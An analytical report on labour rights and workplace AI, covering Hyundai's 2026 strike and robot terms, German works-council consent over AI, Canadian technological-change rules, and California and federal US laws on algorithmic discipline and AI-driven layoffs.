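On 24 June, more than 86 per cent of Hyundai's union members voted to strike. The next day a state mediation committee suspended its work, which gave the union the legal right to walk out. Members refused overtime, and on 13 July they began a series of partial strikes. On 21 August they stopped work for a full eight-hour shift, the first full-day strike since 2016. 최 (2026) counts 15 walkouts in *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원*.

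Each worker struck for 60 hours, and because the plants run two shifts, the lines lost 120 hours. Industry sources cited in The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) estimated that Hyundai built about 55,200 fewer vehicles and lost more than 2.3 trillion won ($1.7 billion) in sales. Lee (2026), *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, published the same day, put the lost sales at more than 1 trillion won.

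The higher figure fits the number of vehicles better, at about 42 million won ($30,000) each. The 1 trillion won figure would mean 18 million won ($13,000) each, which is low for a new Hyundai. Neither figure measures lost profit, because the company did not have to buy parts for cars it did not build, and it can make up some of the output later. The workers lost about seven and a half days' pay each.

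New technology was one of the issues that held up a deal, but the order of events suggests that it was not the main one. On 6 July, a week before the first walkout, 이데일리's *현대차 노사 '미래 협약'…AI·배터리·공장 운영까지 노조와 협의한다* (2026) reported that Hyundai and its union were close to a special accord on AI, electric-vehicle plants and batteries. A day later, 양 (2026), in *현대차 노사, 임단협 장기화 조짐…14차 교섭 '분수령'*, reported that they were also moving closer on pay but remained far apart on retirement and hiring. 최's summary of the disputed issues lists pay, bonuses, retirement and reinstatement, but not robots. Some coverage still presented the walkouts as a fight about robots, and Yoo (2026), in *S. Korea*, called them the first strike ever over a humanoid robot.

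### The August settlement

The two sides reached a tentative agreement early on 25 August, after talks that ran through the night.

| Issue | What the union wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly base pay | 149,600 won more | 100,000 won ($72) more |
| Performance bonus | 30 per cent of net profit | 400 per cent of base pay, 12.7 million won and 15 shares |
| Regular bonus | An increase | Further talks in 2027 |
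| Retirement at 60 | A later age | 65, if the law changes |
| Hiring | New production workers | 200 in late 2027 and 300 in 2028 |
| Dismissed workers | Reinstatement | Further discussion |
| AI and robots | Guaranteed jobs and conditions | Shared information and joint discussion |

The union valued the whole package at around 40 million won a member, roughly half of what members would have received from the profit-share demand alone. If the retirement age rises, Hyundai will not extend its "wage peak" system, which cuts the pay of older workers. The company also agreed to drop ten court-ordered asset seizures that it had obtained while claiming damages over union activity, worth 21.37 billion won by the union's count (Lee (2026), *Hyundai Motor Reaches Tentative Labor-Management Agreement*).

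Kia's union settled without a strike later the same day, for the same rise in base pay and the same cash bonus, with more shares. Because the Kia deal came hours after Hyundai's, Kia's workers may have benefited from the Hyundai strikes, so the similar terms do not show that Hyundai's workers gained nothing by striking. *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'* (홍, 2026) also describes a separate Kia accord on job security, in which the union and management promise to work together on competitiveness so that it leads to stable employment.

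Hyundai's union members approved the deal on 31 August, with 19,183 of the 31,166 voters (61.55 per cent) in favour and 11,914 against (Choi, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union approves tentative wage agreement, with 61.55% in favor*). The yes votes came from only 48.4 per cent of all members, compared with the 86 per cent who had backed a strike in June. In *Hyundai autoworkers’ union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026), the World Socialist Web Site blames the union for isolating workers at different companies from one another. The site opposes union leaders generally, but more than a third of voters also voted against the deal. As in the Hollywood ballots, members voted on the whole package, not the technology terms alone.

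Since the vote, Hyundai has focused on making up lost production and launching new models. There are no public reports of any talks under the AI terms.

### What the union obtained on robots

The union asked for a job guarantee but did not get one. Hyundai promised to share information about new projects and how it carries them out, and to respond jointly with the union to changes in the industry. The two sides also agreed to discuss employment when the company rolls out new businesses, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026). In return, the union accepted that robotics and "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines, are essential to the company's future.

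As reported, these terms set no notice period, name no arbitrator and do not specify how many people must work alongside the machines, unlike the American dockworkers' contract, which does so for cranes. The phrase "new businesses" could also cause disputes. A robot that fits doors on an existing line in Ulsan is not obviously a new business, although it might count as a new project, which would entitle the union to information about it.

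The 500 new jobs are the firmest part of the deal. In *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, 권 and 황 (2026) report the view that the two sides traded the pace of automation against job security. But 500 people are only 1.3 per cent of the membership, and the reported terms set no minimum for the total workforce. If 2 per cent of members retired each year, for example, about 1,600 would leave over two years, so Hyundai could hire all 500 and still employ 1,100 fewer people. The company is also rebuilding one of its Ulsan plants and another production line, so it will have to move many workers to new posts whatever happens with Atlas.

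The promise on retirement may make a later dispute over robots harder to avoid. An employer can bring in machines without dismissing anyone if enough people retire each year. If the law raises the retirement age to 65, fewer workers would retire each year, and Hyundai would have to introduce robots more slowly, find other work for people or cut jobs.

Hyundai conceded nothing that would slow its robot plans, and the union kept its right to fight those plans later. The wider collective agreement comes up for negotiation in 2027, a year before Atlas is due in Georgia. A strike in Ulsan then would still stop production that robots could not make up.

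## Technology rights in German and Canadian labour law

Hyundai's union obtained only a promise of information and discussion about robots. A German works council has more power, because an employer needs its consent before introducing most software that can record what staff do. Canadian law gives unions a weaker right, which sometimes allows those in federally regulated industries to reopen their contracts, and strike, over a new technology.

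### What a German works council can refuse

The Works Constitution Act bans strikes in disputes between a works council and an employer, and requires the two to meet at least once a month. Pay is mostly left to the unions, because a works agreement, the written contract between council and employer, may not cover pay or conditions that a collective agreement normally sets.

Section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act lists the subjects on which an employer needs the works council's consent. They include how working hours are spread across the week, bonus rates, and "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees", in the English text published by the Federal Ministry of Justice. A supermarket would therefore need its council's consent for rota software, both for the hours it assigns and for the records it keeps.

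German courts read "designed to monitor" as "able to monitor", so the employer's intentions do not matter. In 2016 the Federal Labour Court held that a blood-donation service needed its works council's consent for the comment function on its Facebook page, because visitors could post complaints about individual staff. Markgraf (2024), a lawyer who describes the consent right as a frequent obstacle to IT projects, notes that it also covers systems that only store such data. Südwesttextil's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a textile employers' guide, concludes that AI systems regularly need consent.

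The works council's right is much weaker against job losses. If an AI project amounts to a major change in the business, the employer must negotiate with the council over whether and how to carry it out, but the council cannot force an agreement on those questions. It can force a "social plan" to compensate the people affected, according to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026). This resembles American effects bargaining, except that a German employer cannot simply wait for an impasse. A council could try to trade its consent to the software for a promise on jobs, but if the talks fail, the body that settles the dispute over monitoring has no obvious power to impose that promise.

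### From first plan to works agreement

If an insurer in Cologne wants an AI assistant to summarise every customer call, it must tell the works council while it is still planning, hand over the relevant documents, and discuss the effects on staff early enough for objections to change the plan. Parliament added AI to this rule by name in 2021. The insurer must explain how the tool works, but it does not have to write new documents for the council.

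The council can then bring in an outside expert. On most subjects it has to show that it needs one, but since 2021 the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever a council assesses AI. According to *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the digital industry association Bitkom, an employer can no longer object that the council already knows enough or that the IT department can answer its questions. The two sides must still agree on the person, the scope of the work and the fee. If they cannot, the council can ask a labour court to give consent in the employer's place.

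Next they negotiate over what the assistant can reveal and how the insurer may use it. CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, whose automatic meeting minutes show who said what. Call summaries would similarly show which agent took a call and how the customer reacted. The council might accept the summaries but bar managers from using them to rank agents. While talks continue, the two sides can sign what Gehrmann and colleagues call a toleration agreement, which lets the tool run on trial while the council audits it.

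If they cannot agree, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and the two sides agree on an independent chair or have the labour court choose one. Suppose each side appoints two members, who split over whether managers may see figures for individual agents or only for teams. The chair does not take part in the first vote, so it is tied 2 to 2. After more discussion, the committee votes again with the chair, whose vote decides the matter 3 to 2. The award then replaces the missing agreement. Either side can challenge it in court within two weeks on the ground that the committee exceeded its powers. The insurer pays for the whole process.

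The council's consent right therefore stops the employer from acting alone, but it is not a veto, since the chair can side with the employer. If the insurer switched the assistant on without an agreement or an award, the council could seek an injunction, and a court might find that staff did not have to follow instructions based on the system.

The works agreement binds the insurer directly. Either side can end it with three months' notice, but on subjects that need consent, the old terms continue until new ones replace them.

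### The Hamburg ruling on ChatGPT

The right does not cover cases where the employer cannot see the data. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court decided what appears to be the first German case on works councils and generative AI. The employer, a global manufacturer of medical technology, published guidelines on its intranet that let staff use ChatGPT for work. Staff used it voluntarily, through private accounts and at their own expense, according to Fingerle and Schubert (2024). The works council sought a temporary injunction to stop the use of ChatGPT and similar tools and to have the guidelines taken down.

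The court refused. Bird & Bird reports that the court saw no risk of the employer monitoring staff, because they used ChatGPT voluntarily and only through a web browser. It also rejected the council's claims under the parts of section 87 on workplace conduct and health. Schulke and Papke, who discuss the case in *Germany*, were the lawyers who obtained the decision.

The ruling has a narrow reach because it came from a court of first instance in urgent proceedings and, as Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024) stresses, the employer supplied no AI system of its own. An employer that buys business accounts and can read the usage logs is in a different position, because those logs could show who used the tool, when and for what. Under the Hamburg arrangement, employers also lose control over where staff paste confidential information. A company that moves to its own licensed system for that reason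 will probably need its works council's consent.

A later ruling narrowed the consent right further. Works councils often want an agreement to specify where the employer stores personal data and when it deletes the data. On 5 December 2024 the regional labour court for Hesse held that data protection is not part of the consent right over monitoring, so a council cannot force the employer to accept terms on it. The council still has a general duty to see that the employer obeys laws that protect employees, and data protection law applies with or without an agreement. No ruling since Hamburg appears to have widened the consent right for AI.

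### What the EU AI Act requires employers to tell workers

The EU AI Act adds a duty to inform, but no right of consent. Under Article 26(7), an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk AI system at work. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, allocate tasks according to a person's behaviour, evaluate performance, or help decide promotions and dismissals. A general assistant that drafts emails is not normally high-risk. App-based workers have separate rights under the Platform Work Directive.

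The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems. The European Parliament and the member states backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems used in employment. A ban on most software that reads workers' emotions has applied since 2 February 2025.

In a German workplace with a works council, the delay makes little difference, because the Works Constitution Act already requires the employer to explain its plans to use AI, whether or not the system is high-risk. The delay matters more to workers without a council. The AI Act gives them notice that a system will be used on them, but no way to bargain over it.

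### Whether consent rights slow down AI

Employers complain that the consent right delays projects. The law firm Luther argues that some works councils obstruct software just to exercise their rights. The Act sets no deadline for ordinary negotiations, so a council that keeps asking questions can delay a tool until the employer calls in the conciliation committee.

The best recent data show AI spreading in German workplaces that have works councils. For *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt*, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026) surveyed 385 such workplaces by telephone in 2024 and 440 in 2025. The share with at least one AI application in regular use rose from 50 to 62 per cent. The survey covered workplaces with at least 50 employees in industries well suited to AI, so its figures are higher than the national average. Because every workplace had a council, the study cannot show how much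 faster, if at all, AI would have spread without one. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker made that comparison for robots and found that councils did not prevent adoption.

Works councils may have little effect on speed partly because many do not use their rights. Only about half said management regularly involved them when it introduced new technology, and fewer were regularly involved in planning it. Just 17 per cent had used the right to an outside expert on AI, and half had done nothing to build up their knowledge of it.

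Works agreements covering AI are becoming more common. In 2024, only four of the 224 councils interviewed had an agreement specifically on AI; in 2025, 31 of 233 did, or 13 per cent. Among the 160 workplaces that took part in both years, the number rose from two to 12. General IT agreements that also cover AI became more common too, rising from 25 to 37 per cent. But more workplaces regularly use AI than have either kind of agreement, so some employers must be using it under older or vaguer rules, or under none.

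One reason is that works councils and management do not always agree on what counts as AI. In 2025, 28 per cent of councils reported a dispute over this, up from 22 per cent. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suggest that cost may be a factor, since the employer has to pay for an expert if the software is AI. An agreement can settle the question by adopting a definition. vbw's *Muster Betriebsvereinbarung zur Nutzung von KI* (2026), a model agreement from a Bavarian employers' association, uses the one in the AI Act.

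There is less evidence on whether councils change how employers use AI. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack found in their 2024 data that staff accepted AI more readily where management involved the council and employees. That may be because involvement improves the tools, or because well-run companies both consult people and choose better software. Of the managers who saw productivity gains from AI, 40 per cent said they used the gains to save on staff and 82 per cent to improve quality. Managers may prefer to report quality improvements, and without a comparison group of workplaces that have no council, the data cannot show that councils led managers to favour quality.

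In *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), the German trade union confederation (DGB) calls for new, clear rules on co-determination over AI. According to Covington, the governing coalition wants to make it easier and quicker for employers to introduce AI while respecting the consent right, and expects employers' associations and unions to propose how. As of July 2026, German law had not changed.

### Technological change in Canadian law

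Canada's federal rules grew out of a railway dispute. In 1964 Canadian National planned to run trains straight through towns where crews had always changed over, and workers walked out. Samuel Freedman, the judge who investigated, recommended that the railway negotiate such changes even while a contract was in force. Parliament put a version of this recommendation into the Canada Labour Code in the early 1970s.

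The Canada Labour Code covers industries such as banking, telecommunications, railways, airlines and ports, which employ about 6 per cent of Canadian workers. The provinces regulate most other workplaces. British Columbia has its own rule on technological change, but Ontario's labour relations law has none, so unions there depend on their contracts.

| | Canada Labour Code | British Columbia's Labour Relations Code |
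|---|---|---|
| What counts | A new kind of equipment or material, and a resulting change in how the employer operates | Any measure, policy, practice or change |
| Who must be affected | A "significant number" of employees under the contract | The same |
| Notice | 120 days | 60 days |
| What the union can do | Ask the federal labour board for permission to reopen the contract | Meet the employer and try to agree on an adjustment plan |
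| If talks fail | The union can strike; the employer can go ahead | The employer can go ahead; the union cannot strike until the contract expires |

Suppose a telephone company wants an AI assistant to take over calls from many of its agents on 1 September. The company must notify the union by 4 May, describing the change, the number and type of employees affected, and the likely effects on them. The union then has 30 days to apply to the Canada Industrial Relations Board. To win, the union must show that the change will "substantially and adversely" affect the conditions or job security of a significant number of employees.

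The company may not introduce the assistant while the Board considers the application. If the Board grants permission, the two sides bargain over job security or help for the agents, such as retraining. If they fail to agree, they go through the same conciliation steps as in ordinary contract talks, a process that takes about three months. The company may introduce the assistant only after these steps, and the agents may then strike even though their contract has not expired. If the company had given no notice, the Board could have halted the change for up to 120 days and ordered back pay and reinstatement for anyone who had lost a job.

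A mid-contract strike is a stronger sanction than most American unions have, but Canadian unions have rarely used the federal route, and no official count of cases appears to exist. Much of the reason is that the Code lets contracts opt out. The federal notice and reopening rules do not apply if the contract has its own procedure for settling disputes over technology, or if it helps workers adjust and states that the Code's rules do not apply. Many contracts contain such terms, so a union may have given up the statutory right years before the technology existed.

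The definition also covers software poorly. An employer that adds AI to computers it already owns can argue that it has not introduced a new kind of equipment. An employer that introduces a tool one department at a time can argue that no single step affects a significant number of people. British Columbia's definition avoids the first problem because it counts any change in policy or practice, but an employer there faces no penalty for attending the meetings and rejecting every proposal. An adjustment plan becomes enforceable, like the rest of the contract, only if the employer agrees to it.

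Unions seldom use these rules, so the rules have probably not slowed the adoption of technology much. They may have indirectly encouraged employers to accept contract terms on retraining and severance in exchange for exemption from the Code, but nobody appears to have measured this effect.

Federal government employees fall under a separate statute without these rules, so their unions have to win technology terms in their own contracts. The largest group's contract has long required 180 days' notice of technological change that significantly alters jobs or working conditions. The difficulty in a new round of talks is whether that clause covers AI added through an update to software staff already use.

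### Canadian disputes over AI in 2026

During a review in 2024, unions in British Columbia asked the province to add AI to its labour law. They have since tried to win AI terms in their contracts, mostly without success. In *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?*, Crystal Braunwarth, co-chair of the provincial labour federation's AI committee, told Phan Nay (2026) that employers were "just flat out refusing to bargain AI language". Braunwarth said unions representing dockworkers, health-care workers and teachers had all heard the same argument, that AI is changing too fast.

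The talks at the British Columbia Institute of Technology, a public college, show how that argument works in practice. Its staff association, which has 1,800 members, proposed mentioning AI in the contract's clause on technological change, setting up a joint committee on AI, and requiring disclosure of any AI tracking tools and human review of AI decisions on hiring and discipline. Chris Hudson, a vice-president of the institute, said the pace of change made it "impractical" to agree on wording, and noted that the institute already had an AI council made up of its own leaders. The association was not persuaded, but dropped the proposals rather than delay a settlement, which members ratified in May.

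Hudson's point is a weak reason to refuse a committee, because a committee can take up new tools as they appear. The province's teachers asked only for a committee, and their union says the employer would not discuss it. But the college staff's decision shows that AI was not among their most urgent demands, so the employer risked little by refusing.

Film workers in the same province did better. Local 891 of the stage employees' union IATSE represents about 10,000 people. Its contract requires the employer to consult the union before deploying an AI tool, and protects workers from liability if a tool they were told to use breaks copyright law. Braunwarth, who works for the local, offers the contract as a model for others but admits it "needs a revamp". The contract builds on terms that other IATSE locals had already won from film employers.

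In Ontario, the main public-sector unions have made AI protections a standard demand. The Ontario Public Service Employees Union (OPSEU) says it raises AI at almost every bargaining table. The Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE) wants to ban employers from collecting biometric data or using emotion recognition, and to keep AI out of discipline and dismissal, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). CUPE advises local branches in its 2025 guide that no single AI clause will protect members and that they should build up protections over several rounds of talks.

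On 17 August 2026, OPSEU lost its most important test so far. Ontario bars hospital workers from striking, so when talks fail, a panel of arbitrators sets the terms of the contract, a process called interest arbitration. In this case, which covered 14,000 employees at 57 hospitals, the union wanted the hospitals to give notice whenever they expected to use AI. The panel refused because it considered the contract's existing clause on technological change broad enough to cover changes related to AI.

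Despite the refusal, the union can quote the panel's reasoning against a hospital that claims a new AI tool falls outside the old clause. But the union did not get automatic notice of every AI project, which would have told it about tools before anyone had to argue over whether they changed jobs enough to count. Interest arbitrators also tend to award what similar workers have already won in free bargaining, so unions that cannot strike may have to wait for others to win such a clause first.

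One Ontario union that could strike did get new wording on AI. *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI* (Wexler, 2026) reports that more than 6,100 administrative and technical staff at the University of Toronto, members of the United Steelworkers, came close to a walkout at the start of the autumn term. The university had announced that it would save $20 million by not replacing people who left. It settled at the last moment, agreeing to more job protection and a "letter of intent" on AI. The letter recognises the need to protect employees' data and to have human judgement in employment decisions, offers AI training, and provides for monitoring of AI's effects on administrative work. Feyisama Adara, a member of the union's bargaining team, called it "the first point on the board". The letter offers no outright protection against replacement by AI.

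## Proposed American laws on AI at work

A contract clause protects only the workers under that contract, and most American workers have no union contract. Unions represented 16.5 million workers in 2025, the highest number in 16 years, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Union membership rose in 2025*. The share of workers represented rose only from 11.1 to 11.2 per cent. Membership is lower because some represented workers never join the union. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026) puts it at 10.0 per cent, down from 20.1 per cent in 1983.

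Unions are weakest in some of the offices where generative AI can do the most. Bloomberg Law's *BLS Data Show Union Membership Stable Despite Challenges* (2026) reports that 5.9 per cent of private-sector workers are members, against 32.9 per cent in the public sector. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union membership rate 10.0 percent in 2025* (2026) puts the rate at 2.1 per cent in professional and business services and 1.5 per cent in finance. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) quotes Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, as saying that without legislation "you're doing it contract by contract, court by court".

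Unions have therefore asked legislators for rules that also cover non-union workers. In September 2026 California enacted limits on dismissal by software and a rule on reporting layoffs caused by AI. The comparable federal bills have not become law, nor have the main proposals to make bargaining easier.

### California's vetoed bill of 2025

State senator Jerry McNerney introduced the first "No Robo Bosses Act", SB 7, in March 2025. It would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). It would also have barred them from using such systems to punish workers for unionising or to infer characteristics such as religion. Legislators removed workers' rights to appeal and to sue from the bill before passing it, according to CSDA (2025),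 an association of local public agencies.

Business groups still objected. The CHRO Association, which represents human resources executives, described the bill as one of the strictest controls on workplace AI in the country and said its members would face heavy notice and record-keeping duties. In *One Big Beautiful Veto Request*, Lilly (2025) asked Governor Gavin Newsom, on behalf of the technology trade group NetChoice, to veto SB 7 and four other bills. Lilly argued that the bills would damage the state's competitive climate and noted that technology companies' money had helped close the state's budget deficit.

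Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025. In his veto message, quoted by CSDA, he agreed that unregulated use of these systems can harm workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also criticised "overly broad restrictions" and said the bill did not directly address misuse, HR Dive reported.

The complaint about notices has some merit, because workers who get one for every scheduling or payroll tool may stop reading them. It is a weaker reason for rejecting the rule on dismissals, which dealt with a specific misuse. Newsom signed a similar rule a year later.

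### How SB 947 works

McNerney's second bill, SB 947, passed the Assembly by 53 votes to 14 and the Senate by 28 to 10. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) requires employers to notify workers only after a decision, so it leaves out the notices Newsom had objected to.

If a warehouse's software flags a picker for too much idle time and recommends dismissal, the employer may not act on the recommendation alone. An employer that "primarily relies" on the software must have a person corroborate the decision, using the data behind the recommendation or other evidence, such as the picker's personnel file or witness interviews. The employer may not use the recommendation if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

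An employer that goes ahead must give the picker a separate notice in plain language when it announces the dismissal. The notice must say that the employer relied primarily on software and that a person checked the result. It must also name someone to contact and explain that retaliation is illegal. The picker can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of the personal data the software used.

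The human check is weaker than it sounds because the reviewer may use the same data as the software. If the picker spent 40 minutes training a recruit and the scanner recorded that time as idle, the scan log will appear to confirm the software's recommendation. The June version of the California Legislature's *SB 947* still required an independent investigation, but the final law does not, and it gives the picker no right to appeal.

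Legislators made other cuts, which CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) lists version by version. Earlier drafts let workers sue for damages and obtain a copy of 12 months of their data. They also covered "workers" and the deactivation of accounts, whereas the final law covers only employees. Drivers therefore get no protection from deactivation if an app treats them as contractors.

The penalty is $500 per violation. Amazon's Baltimore site once dismissed about 300 people in a year. A California warehouse that did the same without the required check would owe $150,000, assuming one violation per dismissal. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can also sue and seek punitive damages. If they show that an employer used software in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it followed the law or did not primarily rely on the software.

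A collective agreement can waive SB 947, but only if the waiver is explicit and the agreement provides its own protection from algorithmic management. A union could use the waiver to replace the state's procedure with something stronger, such as arbitration before a dismissal takes effect.

### California's other new laws

SB 947 was one of nine AI bills that unions had pressed Newsom to sign, warning that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven and vetoed two that concerned health-care workers (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*).

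Several of these laws ban particular uses of AI outright, so workers do not have to prove how much a manager relied on it. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists bans on AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms and on software that infers workers' emotions or collects their neural data. Another law keeps licensed professionals, not AI, in charge of clinical decisions. Earlier in September, Newsom had signed laws that stop the California State University from replacing its faculty with AI and require public-school staff to be human.

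The emotion rule may help workers such as Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser. Pillion told Johnson that a hoarse voice had caused difficulties with software that scores empathy on calls. People will probably dispute whether an empathy score infers an emotional state or only measures how someone speaks.

Annette Bernhardt, who directs the technology and work programme at the Berkeley Labor Center, called the package a breakthrough but said "there's much more to be done" (Merchant 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*).

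### The federal No Robot Bosses Act

On 3 December 2025, Representative Suzanne Bonamici and two colleagues, one of them a Republican, introduced a broader bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *No Robot Bosses Act* (2025). In June 2026, Senator Markey's office announced a Senate version and a separate bill on workplace surveillance in *Senators Markey and Schatz Introduce No Robot Bosses Act* (2026).

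| | California's SB 947 | Federal bill, as drafted for the House |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees, including those of state and local government | Employees, contractors and job applicants, if the employer has at least 11 |
| Decisions covered | Discipline and dismissal | Hiring, firing, pay, schedules and other terms of work |
| Notice before use | None | A description of the system, what it measures and how to appeal |
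| Human review | A person corroborates the result, possibly from the same data | An experienced person independently corroborates the result |
| Information afterwards | A description of the worker's own data, on request | An explanation and a machine-readable copy of the data, within seven days |
| Appeal | None | To a qualified person other than the first reviewer |
| Opting out | None | The worker can choose a human manager |

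Under the House text, the picker could tell a second person about the training session and have the dismissal reconsidered. The employer would also have to test the system before using it, commission an independent test for discrimination every year and publish the results.

Newsom's objection to SB 7 applies even more strongly to this bill. It covers software that aids a decision or only collects data, and exempts only background infrastructure such as web hosting and data storage. A shop with 12 staff that ranked their sales in a spreadsheet to award bonuses would apparently have to get the spreadsheet independently tested every year. Legislators could avoid this by limiting the testing rules to larger employers or to systems that infer something about a person.

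### Notice of layoffs caused by AI

California already requires employers with at least 75 people at a site to give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more within 30 days. SB 951, which Newsom signed with SB 947, requires more detail in that notice. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), an employer must disclose when AI or other automation caused the layoffs "in whole or in substantial part". In that case it must also list the number and type of jobs, the tasks it will automate and the kind of technology, under the heading "This notice is for a technology displacement". The state will publish quarterly totals.

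An earlier version, from May, would have required 90 days' notice for AI layoffs that affected 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, Reed Smith reported. The final law gives workers more information but leaves the 60 days' notice and the threshold of 50 unchanged.

Legislators wanted the information partly to understand how automation affects jobs. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026) noted that policymakers lacked reliable data on when and how automation leads to layoffs, even though employers increasingly cited AI as a reason for them. The state must also report by 1 January 2028 on how AI affects hiring, including cases where employers permanently stop recruiting for an occupation. That report may matter more than the notices, because employers so far appear to have responded to generative AI mainly by hiring fewer young people.

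In March 2025 New York began asking a similar question on its form for reporting mass layoffs. Employers that tick the box for technological innovation or automation must name the technology. By early 2026 about 160 companies had filed notices, and none had ticked the box.

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter on layoffs, unfilled positions, hiring and retraining due to AI. Because it counts unfilled positions, it would capture job losses that layoff notices miss. Congressman Horsford's office announced a House version in June (*Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs*, 2026).

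### Why employers may not name AI

An honest employer may not know whether AI caused its job cuts. Suppose a software company gives its support staff an AI assistant, loses a large customer and needs money for new computers, then cuts 60 of its 300 support jobs. Any of the three could be the cause, and the company might have cut 30 jobs without the assistant. California's phrase "substantial part" leaves the company to judge whether the assistant's role was large enough to count.

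The company also has reasons not to mention AI. Mentioning it could bring bad publicity and upset remaining staff. If its workers have a union, the admission could help prove that the company broke a notice clause or owes the extra severance that some contracts provide when AI eliminates jobs. SB 951 adds no separate penalty for failing to mention AI.

Other job losses do not appear on the form. A company that lays off 45 people in March and 45 in May stays below California's threshold each time. A company that does not replace people who leave has no layoffs to report. A company that gives work to a contractor that uses AI, as Montefiore did with the work of its 12 nurses, can attribute the cuts to outsourcing.

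Some employers have the opposite incentive, since investors may prefer to hear that AI has made a company more efficient than that its sales are weak. Official counts could therefore be too low and public announcements exaggerated. Regulators could compare the two and ask a company why it had cited AI to its shareholders but not on the form.

### The PRO Act

Congress could make it easier for workers to negotiate their own rules on AI instead of regulating each use. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a brief published on 30 November 2026 with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups, argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs and that unions let them win protection. It recommends bills such as the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act. The House passed versions of that bill in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate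 never did.

The PRO Act would stop employers from permanently replacing strikers, fine those that unlawfully dismiss organisers, and widen the definition of an employee. If 90 days of talks did not produce a first contract, either side could ask for mediation, and if that failed after 30 days, arbitrators would write a contract lasting two years. Under these rules, Amazon's workers on Staten Island, who have waited more than four years for talks, could have had a contract within months of their union's certification.

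Arbitration would not guarantee terms on AI, as Ontario's hospital workers found in 2026. The PRO Act leaves open whether an employer must bargain over a decision to automate. Once the first contract had expired, an employer could still automate after an impasse. The contracts the brief cites as successes come mostly from established unions, so new unions might win less.

### Sectoral bargaining and standards boards

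*Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition*, a report by Aurelia Glass that the Center for American Progress published on 21 October 2026, argues that even strong union membership is sometimes not enough to protect workers. The Roosevelt Institute, another progressive think tank, also proposed sectoral bargaining in November.

The case for a single agreement covering competing employers is that it stops them from undercutting each other on staffing. Suppose two call centres each charge clients $5 a call, and one agrees with its union that a person will handle every complaint, which adds $1 to the cost of a call. The other can keep its price at $5 and take the first one's clients. If one agreement covers both, neither can undercut the other by using fewer people. The East Coast ports work this way, since neighbouring terminals have the same rule on crane operators.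 But the agreement would not cover a call centre abroad, so this approach works best for jobs that cannot move.

The National Labor Relations Act largely prevents states from writing their own bargaining rules for the employees it covers. Massachusetts could write rules for ride-hailing drivers because companies treat them as independent contractors, whom the act excludes. States can still set minimum standards for all workers, and some have given that job to an industry standards board.

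Minnesota set up a board for nursing homes in 2023. Three of its nine members represent workers, three represent employers and three come from state agencies. The board studies pay and conditions, proposes minimum standards, takes public comments and then votes. If the workers' and employers' members disagree, the state's members decide. The standards apply to every nursing home in the state, with or without a union. In 2024 the board adopted time-and-a-half pay on 11 public holidays and a minimum wage of $19 an hour for 2026, with higher rates for certified staff.

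A similar board could require employers to give notice before software changes staffing levels, or to let nurses overrule the software. Such a board differs from a union because the state appoints the members who represent workers, workers cannot strike to change a vote, and a new governor can appoint different people. A board also meets too seldom to judge whether each program is safe, so it would be better at setting general procedures.

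### Cost, delay and hiring

Employers' lawyers argue that these laws take away much of the reason to buy the software. A law firm warned on Mondaq that an earlier version of SB 947 would arguably limit any efficiency gains from automated discipline. CDF Labor Law (2026) reads the final law as requiring a manager to go through evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and interviews. The statute lists these only as examples of supporting evidence, so the burden is lighter. If a review took an hour of a manager's time at $60, a warehouse that dismissed 300 people a year would spend $18,000 a year on reviews.

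Under the 90-day notice rule that legislators dropped from SB 951, a company that laid off 50 people on $25 an hour would have paid them for about 21 more working days, or $4,200 each and $210,000 in total. The company would lose that money if the new system was ready on time, but much less if it still needed the staff while it fixed faults in the system.

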